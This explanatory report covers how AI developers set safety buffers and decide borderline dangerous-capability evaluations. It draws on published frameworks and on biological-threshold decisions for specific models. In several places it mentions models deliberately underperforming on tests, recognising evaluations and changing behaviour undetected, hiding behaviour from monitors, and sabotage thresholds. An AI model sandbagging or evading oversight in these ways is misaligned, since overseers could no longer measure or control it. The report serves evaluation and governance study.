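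Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The shipbuilder's analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life saved, but a good engineer would include them anyway. Hansson also warns that engineers often have too little data to tell one plausible probability distribution from another, and that the choice of distribution matters most for extreme outcomes. The 1 in 450 figure from the lognormal example is therefore much less reliable than it looks.

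Spaceflight provides some evidence of how large such errors can be. In 1982 a contractor estimated the chance of losing a Space Shuttle's crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A much later reconstruction, using what NASA had learned from the Challenger and Columbia disasters, put it at about 1 in 12 for the first flight. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimate that the true risk just before the Challenger disaster was about five times what a detailed risk model would have predicted at the time. By the 87th flight, it was about three times what such a model would have predicted.

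They also looked at 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999. About 28% of the first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7% of all launches. Developers of new AI models, like developers of new rockets, have little experience of how each one behaves in use, but the ratio for rockets can't be applied directly to AI.

This evidence supports adding a margin, but not hiding one in every input. Benjamin and colleagues propose a visible reserve, which engineers can reduce as they gain experience, between the calculated risk and the maximum acceptable risk. Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that safety factors and probability estimates complement each other and that the estimates are particularly useful for setting priorities. A developer can follow both pieces of advice by using its best estimates to compare dangers,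 then adding one explicit buffer before deciding on safeguards.

### Errors in the other direction

A capability test can also make a model look less able than it is. The biggest measured effects come from elicitation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied how scores depend on how much computing a model may use on a problem. Evaluators usually limit this by capping the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes.

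The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models on five benchmarks with token caps ten to a thousand times higher than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the cap rose from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. The models could submit more than one answer, and in half of the runs they learned whether each answer was correct. The team added earlier results from two cybersecurity evaluations run in a similar way.

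Scores on the cybersecurity tests, Humanity's Last Exam and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath improved substantially with larger budgets. Newer models usually scored higher than older ones at the largest budgets, so a test with a fixed, small budget may underestimate each new generation's capabilities by more than the previous one's. A safety buffer wide enough for one model could therefore be too narrow for its successor.

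The right budget depends on which attackers the threshold concerns. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced groups could achieve, while results at low budgets indicate what people with less money could. If a score is still rising at the highest budget tested, the evaluators have measured only part of what the model can do. The runs in which models were told when they were right are more relevant to hacking, where attackers can often check their own results, than to laboratory work.

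The software that organises a model's planning and use of tools, known as a scaffold, also affects test scores. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. That gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

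Among the Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder questions. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. But the simplest scaffold had different web tools from the other two, so part of the gap may be due to the tools.

Starace also cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with more. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, reports that on some tasks METR found larger differences between elicitation methods than between model versions.

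None of these studies measured help with making weapons, and a developer that already elicits its models' capabilities well should expect a smaller gap. Still, differences of 28 or 29 points are about twice the 14-point guard band that covers random error on the laboratory test. Scores can fall further if a model recognises the test or deliberately underperforms, and adding questions would not correct for that.

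### How large a buffer should be

Models can also become more capable between tests. METR's template calls for a full evaluation at least every six months, because new tools and techniques can improve a model that has already been trained. It also calls for one when a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency) reaches four times that of the last model evaluated. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so if each doubling added 6 points to a score, the buffer would need 12 points to cover growth between tests.

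For tests at regular intervals, a developer can calculate the buffer as

B = g + r(T + D) + 1.645s.

Here g is the number of points by which the test is expected to understate the model's capability because elicitation is imperfect, and r is the expected rise in the score per month. T is the number of months between tests, and D is the number of months needed to put safeguards in place. The formula includes both because a model just below the alert threshold may go untested for T months and then unprotected for another D months. The last term allows for uncertainty in the whole estimate, which has standard deviation s, and leaves a 5% chance that the buffer is too small.

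Suppose the developer of the laboratory test expects an elicitation gap of 10 points and progress of 2 points a month. It tests every six months and needs two months to install safeguards, so expected progress takes up 16 points. The standard deviations are 7 points for measurement error, 6 for the elicitation gap and 5 for progress. If these errors are independent,

s = √(7² + 6² + 5²) ≈ 10.5.

The buffer is 10 + 16 + 17.3, or about 43 points, which puts the alert threshold at about 27%. If the developer instead took the 95th percentile of each source of error and added them, the buffer would be about 56 points and the alert threshold about 14%. This would compound the caution again, leaving only about a 1 in 400 chance that the buffer was too small.

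| Testing and progress | Buffer | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months, two months to respond, 2 points a month | 43 points | 27% |
| Every month, safeguards ready, 2 points a month | 27 points | 43% |
| Every six months, two months to respond, 4 points a month | 64 points | 6% |

In these figures, the uncertainty about progress grows in proportion to expected progress. At 4 points a month, the threshold is so low that almost any model would trigger it. The developer would do better to test more often or prepare its safeguards in advance. The calculation also treats every percentage point as equal, so a developer with enough data might prefer to use an item response scale.

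Whether the developer in the first example is too cautious depends on how often it tests and how quickly it can respond. Its scattered precautions led it to round up any model above 30.5%. That bar is about 4 points too high if it tests every six months and needs two months to respond, but about 12 points too low if it tests every month and has its safeguards ready.

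## What the published frameworks say to do in doubt

A safety buffer can flag a model as borderline, but what happens next depends on what the developer has promised in its published safety frameworks. Anthropic's framework has changed most. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect in May 2025, and after a complete rewrite the policy reached version 3.4 (2026) in July 2026. OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026.

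| Framework | What triggers a determination | Default in doubt | Who decides | What follows a crossing | How the decision can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Large rise in capability, or six months of improvements | Round up | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger safeguards, then a test against the next threshold | No stated procedure |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk report every three to six months, with updates between | None stated | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Varies by threshold | Next risk report |
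| OpenAI, Preparedness | Any deployment with a plausible chance of crossing | None stated; further study is an option | Company leadership, on a committee's advice | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Board can reverse it |
| OpenAI, Governance | Tests before deployment | None stated, but OpenAI has rounded up before | As above | No release until remaining risk is acceptable | Updated model report |
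| Google, version 3.1 | First outside release, or a material rise in capability | None stated; an alert threshold triggers closer assessment | An unnamed "governance function" | Safeguards and a review of remaining risk | New evidence after release; alert thresholds can move |
| Meta, version 2 | Each new frontier model | Round up provisionally, for some cyber risks | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Safeguards before release or further development | Harder tests settle a provisional rating |

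None of the six documents gives a cut-off probability. Readers have to infer from the wording how much doubt each company would tolerate.

### When a developer has to decide

The rules about when to assess a model settle some doubtful cases, because a model that nobody has to assess counts as below every threshold. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic ran a full assessment only when a preliminary check found a model "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation. A model with three times the effective compute, finished five months after the last full assessment, needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, asked for it.

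Until October 2024 the interval was three months. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of changes to the policy that it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed elicitation. It also admits that it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic mainly follows a schedule, publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a newly released model if it judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

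OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies more broadly, covering any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards don't address. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, decides unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model.

Google assesses every new frontier model before its first external release, apart from some small, low-risk releases. It reassesses a later version only if the version is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To apply the second condition, Google must already have a view about how close the model is to a threshold, which the full assessment is supposed to establish. Google may run a lighter set of tests to check.

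Some models also inherit a classification. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safeguards for a model distilled or fine-tuned from one it placed below High, unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. Meta presumes that a model with minor modifications keeps the original's rating. This saves a lot of testing, but if the original was wrongly rated below the threshold, so is every model that inherits its rating.

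### The default in doubt

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the clearest rule. To keep a model under its ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, even if outsiders improved it with widely accessible techniques. If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

The showing had four parts. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and consequential ways of causing harm and was not neglecting any substantial risk. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to show that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker could not get sufficiently useful results from a version without safety training. Finally, it had to forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation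 would raise the scores before the next round of tests.

In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated long periods when it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but also could not rule out the risk. During those periods, it would apply the stronger safeguards. If a model came out just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training until those safeguards were ready.

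This rule put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to classify a model as below a threshold. It also applied the same standard to every threshold, regardless of the drawbacks of stronger safeguards, which could produce too much caution when a model might be above two thresholds. The model in the earlier example had a 55% chance of being below the first threshold, a 25% chance of being between the two and a 20% chance of being above the second. Anthropic could not have shown that it was below the first, so it would have upgraded the safeguards and then assessed the model against the second threshold by the same procedure. Given the 20% chance of a crossing, Anthropic would probably have failed to show that the model was below the second threshold too. It would then have had to treat the model as above both, even though the loss table for that example favoured the middle level.

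Version 3.4 has no equivalent rule. Anthropic promises to discuss in each risk report whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous. It says it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed. So if the evidence is inconclusive, the company can say so and still comply with its policy.

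The missing default matters less for CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving its existing safeguards for that threshold. At the higher thresholds, more of the response still depends on whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold, so the missing default leaves more to the company's discretion.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. GovAI concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

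OpenAI relies on judgement. It starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the results alongside all the other evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group can determine that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

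If the model's scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action. The framework has no default for a model that scores above them but has an inconclusive deep dive.

Under its framework, OpenAI leans towards caution when interpreting test results. It treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. If it suspects that a model is deliberately underperforming, it will either find a way to overcome this or use a conservative upper bound on the model's true score. But OpenAI doesn't specify how far above the lower bound the true ability might be. If a model scores 60% on a test where 70% would be dangerous, the committee still has to decide whether a gap of 10 points is enough.

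OpenAI also aims for tests with high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous models that the test flags. The rule-out test in the earlier example had a recall of 95% but a precision of 15%. Most of the models it flags aren't dangerous, so a flag can justify a deep dive but can't replace one.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to stating a default. It reports that "out of an abundance of caution" OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The framework gives this as an example of a safety margin OpenAI has used, but does not promise to do the same every time. The lack of a promise matters most at the Critical level. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified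 adequate safeguards, so treating a borderline model as Critical could be far more disruptive than treating one as High.

Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its main capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. A borderline model may therefore get stronger protection before anyone determines that it has crossed the critical level.

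Google's wording does not cover the case where the closer assessment is inconclusive. Google deems the risk acceptable when the assessment "indicates" that a model has not reached any level, and requires further conditions when the assessment "indicates" that it has reached one.

Meta has the most explicit default among the 2026 frameworks, but only for two kinds of cyberattack: breaking into well-defended networks, and finding and exploiting critical flaws in popular software. Meta first tests the model on simple hacking challenges, such as gaining access to a single vulnerable machine. If the model's success rate over ten attempts is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates it "moderate or lower". If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and delays deployment until it has run harder tests.

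The 75% mark is easier to reach than it looks because only one of the ten attempts has to succeed. A model that solves each challenge on 13% of independent attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. The first stage will therefore probably produce many false alarms, which the harder tests are meant to correct. For break-ins, Meta rates the model "high" if it completes at least one realistic attack on a corporate-scale network without setting off standard defences. For software flaws, Meta looks for working code that exploits a critical vulnerability in a widely used program.

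Meta has no such provisional rating for chemical and biological weapons. Instead, it judges whether the model's performance could "substantially contribute" to an attack, using elicitation meant to show the most the model can do.

### Doubt inside the definition of a threshold

Some thresholds need no separate rule for unclear cases, because their definitions already cover them. In April 2026 Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark a risk of significant but less than severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels if its abilities to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight are strong enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

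In Meta's tests for loss of control, a model meets one of the criteria if it can recognise a test and change its behaviour without detection, or if Meta cannot rule out that ability with reasonable confidence. Meta's critical rating can also apply to a model that introduces a new catastrophic risk whose likelihood or severity nobody can adequately estimate. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems with enough access and ability that it is "plausible" they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

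This approach suits abilities that undermine the tests themselves. A model that can hide its behaviour from monitors might also hide that ability, so a developer that waited for proof might never get it. The drawback is that a model can be classified as having reached a level even if evaluators don't think it has the ability. Someone comparing companies could easily mistake a "cannot rule out" finding at Google for a demonstrated capability.

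Google's other Tracked Capability Level, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm, also helps with borderline cases. When it is unclear whether a model has reached the critical level for these types of attack, the model may well have clearly reached this lower level, in which case Google must already apply safeguards and review the remaining risk. The critical level mainly adds a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and a recommended level of security for the model's weights.

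### How Anthropic redefined two thresholds

Anthropic also changed two of the thresholds themselves. In May 2026 it revised CB-2, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons, to match the threat it was most worried about. It revised the threshold for automating AI research in both April and July.

| Threshold | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons | Raises a team with the skills of new PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme | Replaces the rare expert a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon of catastrophic potential |
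| Automated AI research, by substitution | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost |
| Automated AI research, by speed | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | Double the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |

The new wording for novel weapons is more concrete. Anthropic specifies that the rare experts number perhaps in the hundreds, that the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and that the weapon could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Evaluators can therefore ask whether a model does the job of one of these experts, but they still can't test this directly because nobody can run the whole attack as an experiment.

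Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework no longer has the lower of its two old thresholds for automated research, which was the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but chose to publish a report on sabotage risk as well so that it did not have to rely on that determination alone. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

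In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of growth at that rate is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. The threshold for the speed-based test was that much growth in a single year, whatever the cause.

In version 3.4, Anthropic compares progress with two baselines rather than a fixed number: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If the baseline is ninefold growth a year, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth a year. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.

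In its July revision, Anthropic settled a disputed case by deciding that AI tools do not cross the threshold if they only restore progress to its fastest past rate. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-reinforcing acceleration. Suppose the fastest past rate was ninefold a year, but progress would by now have slowed to threefold a year without AI. If AI tools bring it back up to ninefold, they have doubled the rate, because the field now makes two years of threefold progress in one (3 × 3 = 9), but it is moving no faster than it did before.

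Anthropic considers the speed test met if it observes or expects the doubling, so it can make a determination before any model shows the ability. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so in November 2026.

Other companies rely more on what has already happened. Google has a level that a model reaches only once it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with a substantial effect on the rate of progress. OpenAI's test for Critical is either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Waiting for observed acceleration removes much of the doubt, but it uses up the time a developer needs to install safeguards. A threshold based on forecasts preserves that time but makes a false alarm more likely.

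### Who decides

In all six documents, the company that built the model decides whether it crosses the threshold. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say. Under version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic also needs explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

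OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership makes the final decisions and can act without the group, though the board may reverse those decisions. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer, rate each model. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so outsiders can't tell who decides in a borderline case.

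A developer that counts only its own losses will too rarely classify a model as over the threshold when in doubt. A committee that the CEO appoints may still choose well, but the frameworks set no number for it to aim at or for outsiders to check.

Outside review is the main check on a company's own judgment, and it is usually optional. OpenAI will work with independent evaluators if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. Anthropic must get an external review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete version of the report, and they publish their disagreements, but they can't overrule the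 company. The requirement also applies only after Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, so it is weakest when that is unclear.

### What follows a crossing

The stricter the response to a crossing, the more disruptive a false alarm is. Version 2.2 had some of the strictest responses. If Anthropic could not put the stronger safeguards in place at once, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. If that failed, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the weights were secure enough.

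Meta moved in the other direction when it replaced its 2025 framework. Version 2 changed the response to a critical rating from "stop" to "develop with mitigations", and the response to a high rating from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". It also lowered the threshold for both ratings. A model used to qualify if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the attack depended on it, and now qualifies if it could "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor. More models should therefore qualify, but the response to each is less drastic. The milder responses reduce the burden F in the cut-off formula, which makes rounding up easier to justify.

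Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more of the likely routes to a novel weapon, and to recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to such threats. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding and calls for a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation alone.

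Anthropic commits to delaying development or deployment in some circumstances, but these depend on what its competitors do. One commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Another applies if it has "strong evidence" that all the relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, neither commitment applies, though Anthropic says it could still pause.

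When OpenAI is in doubt about a rival, it keeps its safeguards, whereas Anthropic has no obligation to delay. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but only after it has "rigorously" confirmed that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's.

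### Reversing a decision

The frameworks cover discovering a miss in much more detail than ending a false alarm. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, it updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the risk has materially weakened. For its most capable models, it considers every six months whether an update is due. Google revises its safety cases and safeguards based on incidents and monitoring after a release.

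Neither company says what evidence would move a model back below a threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no procedure for this either, even though it required the company to treat a model as over the threshold whenever it could not rule that out. Meta's provisional cyber rating is the exception, because the rule that raises the rating also specifies the tests that can lower it.

Whether a developer can later drop the safeguards affects whether it should round up. Suppose the safeguards would cost 1 unit over a year and avert 20 units of harm from a dangerous model, both spread evenly, and a conclusive test will be ready after three months. If the developer can drop the safeguards after a reassuring test, rounding up wastes only 0.25 units on a false alarm. Rounding down when the model has crossed the threshold allows 5 units of avoidable harm and saves 0.25 on safeguards, a net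 loss of 4.75. The developer should therefore round up if the chance of a crossing is above 0.25 / (0.25 + 4.75), or 5%. If rounding up is permanent, a false alarm wastes the full 1 unit, and the cut-off rises to 1 / (1 + 4.75), or about 17%. A model with a 15% chance of having crossed should therefore be rounded up only if the decision is reversible.

If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the response plan may include updating the threshold so that the safety buffer "remains appropriate". Google can also change the threshold, or test more often, if models are improving so fast that the buffer has become too small.

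There is a good reason to let Google raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it. The threshold is only an estimate of where closer assessment becomes worthwhile, and if the model proves harmless, that is evidence that the estimate was too low. But Google makes the change after seeing the score, and its framework doesn't limit how far or how often it can do so, so it could move the threshold to suit the result. ILAC asks laboratories to agree on their decision rules before measuring to prevent this. If Google published the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change, outsiders could judge whether it had learned something about the test or had changed the threshold because the result was inconvenient.

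Anthropic's experience shows that a buffer is hard to set in advance. The first version of its policy called for a sixfold buffer in scaling. Anthropic said that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. In October 2024, it replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate how further scaling and research would affect test results.

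### Frameworks written to satisfy the law

Some of this wording exists because of the law. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirement in California's Senate Bill 53 to publish a framework, and as the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In that document, OpenAI commits to including "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't specify how large the margins should be or how to calculate them.

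The legal document also sets a much lower bar for harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet the two documents define their biological capability levels in almost identical words. Counting smaller incidents raises the expected harm from a miss, which lowers the cut-off probability. OpenAI could therefore have reason to round a model up under the Frontier Governance Framework and round the same model down under the Preparedness Framework.

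Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in the Responsible Scaling Policy and deals with the specific definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. It may therefore have a default rule for doubtful cases elsewhere, even though version 3.4 of the policy has none.

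## How developers decided borderline cases in 2025 and 2026

Since May 2025, developers have had to apply these frameworks to models whose tests left real doubt about whether they had crossed a threshold. Developers have usually treated such models as having crossed the lower thresholds, such as helping novices with known weapons, but not the higher ones. The main exception came in September 2026, when OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest level for hacking.

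### Known biological weapons

In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), that none of its models needed yet. The planned protections against misuse were much like the ones the company now uses for models it treats as having CB-1 capabilities.

Anthropic first used the package for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under an earlier version of the CB-1 threshold. In one uplift trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so this result did not show that the model had crossed the threshold. But in its *System card* (2025) for Opus 4, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed it, and released the model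 under ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model whose users averaged 42% in the trial, came out the same day under ordinary safeguards.

Under ASL-3, the company used classifiers to block some user questions about biology and tightened security for the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to a news story on Webull, Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report and said it had found no evidence of misuse. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says the discovery led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from known weapons, though only to "low". In the cut-off formula, this means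 the safeguards had averted a smaller share of the harm than Anthropic believed when it rounded up.

OpenAI made its first decision of this kind in July 2025, two months after Anthropic, when it launched ChatGPT agent. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 the same way the following month.

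In September 2026, OpenAI was still treating borderline models as having crossed this threshold. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for four tests of laboratory knowledge. Because the model refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
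| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four results as above the threshold and therefore treats Astra as High. The third result depends on how the refusals are counted, but it doesn't require assuming that every refused answer would have been right. Astra answered 38 of the test's 60 questions correctly and refused about 16. If it had done as well on the refused questions as on the others, it would have scored about 86%, which is still above the threshold.

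A bigger weakness is that OpenAI thinks the last two tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them. That would leave two tests, one with a result clearly above its threshold and one with a result clearly below. OpenAI says trials in real laboratories may eventually change its conclusion.

### A trial in a real laboratory

One such trial ran from June to August 2025, beginning within weeks of the Opus 4 decision. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues report randomly assigning 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

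Only 5.2% of the people with AI models and 6.6% of those without completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

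These results weakened the case that models of that period had crossed the threshold, but did not settle the question. Only nine people completed the work, four with AI and five without. That outcome is about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the completion rate. A developer that counted a doubling as a crossing, and had put the chance of a crossing at 15%, would lower its estimate to about 6%, just above the 5% cut-off in the running example. It should also give some weight to results on the individual tasks, which mostly favoured the AI group.

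The trial also took months, and developers had released more capable models by the time the results came out in February 2026. Waiting for the results before classifying Opus 4 would have left the model under ordinary safeguards, or unreleased, for most of a year, and its classification would still have been in doubt.

### Novel biological weapons

Anthropic has not treated a borderline model as crossing CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Earlier in 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A model can do that without crossing CB-2, because crossing it requires the ability to replace a rare expert.

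In September 2026, Anthropic had to decide how to classify Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) describes two automated tests relevant to CB-2. In the first, the model received RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment, then had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Anthropic compared it with 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. It counted a model's performance as notable if the model's average beat the 75th percentile of these people, and set a second benchmark at the best person's score. Mythos 5.1's average beat the 75th percentile in both prediction and design. In one of its eight attempts, it also predicted scores better than the best person had.

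In the second test, the model had to predict which modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Using only its own knowledge, it did better than a specialised protein model applied in a simple way, and so passed Anthropic's mark.

Human evaluators found more weaknesses. Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Science fellows at Anthropic tried to design a new or enhanced agent with the model's help, and reviewers considered their plans only marginally feasible.

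A 16-hour exercise came closer to testing the threshold itself. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI models, planned how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams had expertise in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

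This is some evidence that the model can make up for missing expertise. But every team used it, so the exercise could not show how the generalists would have done without it. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought they could not have completed the task alone. With only five teams, differences between individuals could also have hidden the advantage of specialist knowledge.

Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, mainly because the model rarely had original ideas, went along with weak plans, sometimes misreported the findings of papers, and proposed experiments that ignored stated limits on space and staff. The company held this judgement "with some uncertainty". The experts had used an earlier variant without safeguards, and Anthropic suspected that some of the weaknesses were stronger in this variant than in the finished model, which the experts may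 therefore have underestimated.

Anthropic had reason to give the experts' judgement more weight than the automated scores. It describes success on each automated test as necessary but insufficient for the relevant design skills, so the tests can show that a model lacks those skills but not that it has them. Because Mythos 5.1 had passed both tests, neither could support the claim that it was below the threshold, and that claim now depended on the opinions of a few experts.

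The determination made less difference in practice because Anthropic applied the wider restrictions on biology research that it had introduced for Mythos 5, which go beyond those for the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic had therefore already done part of what its framework would require if the model crossed the threshold.

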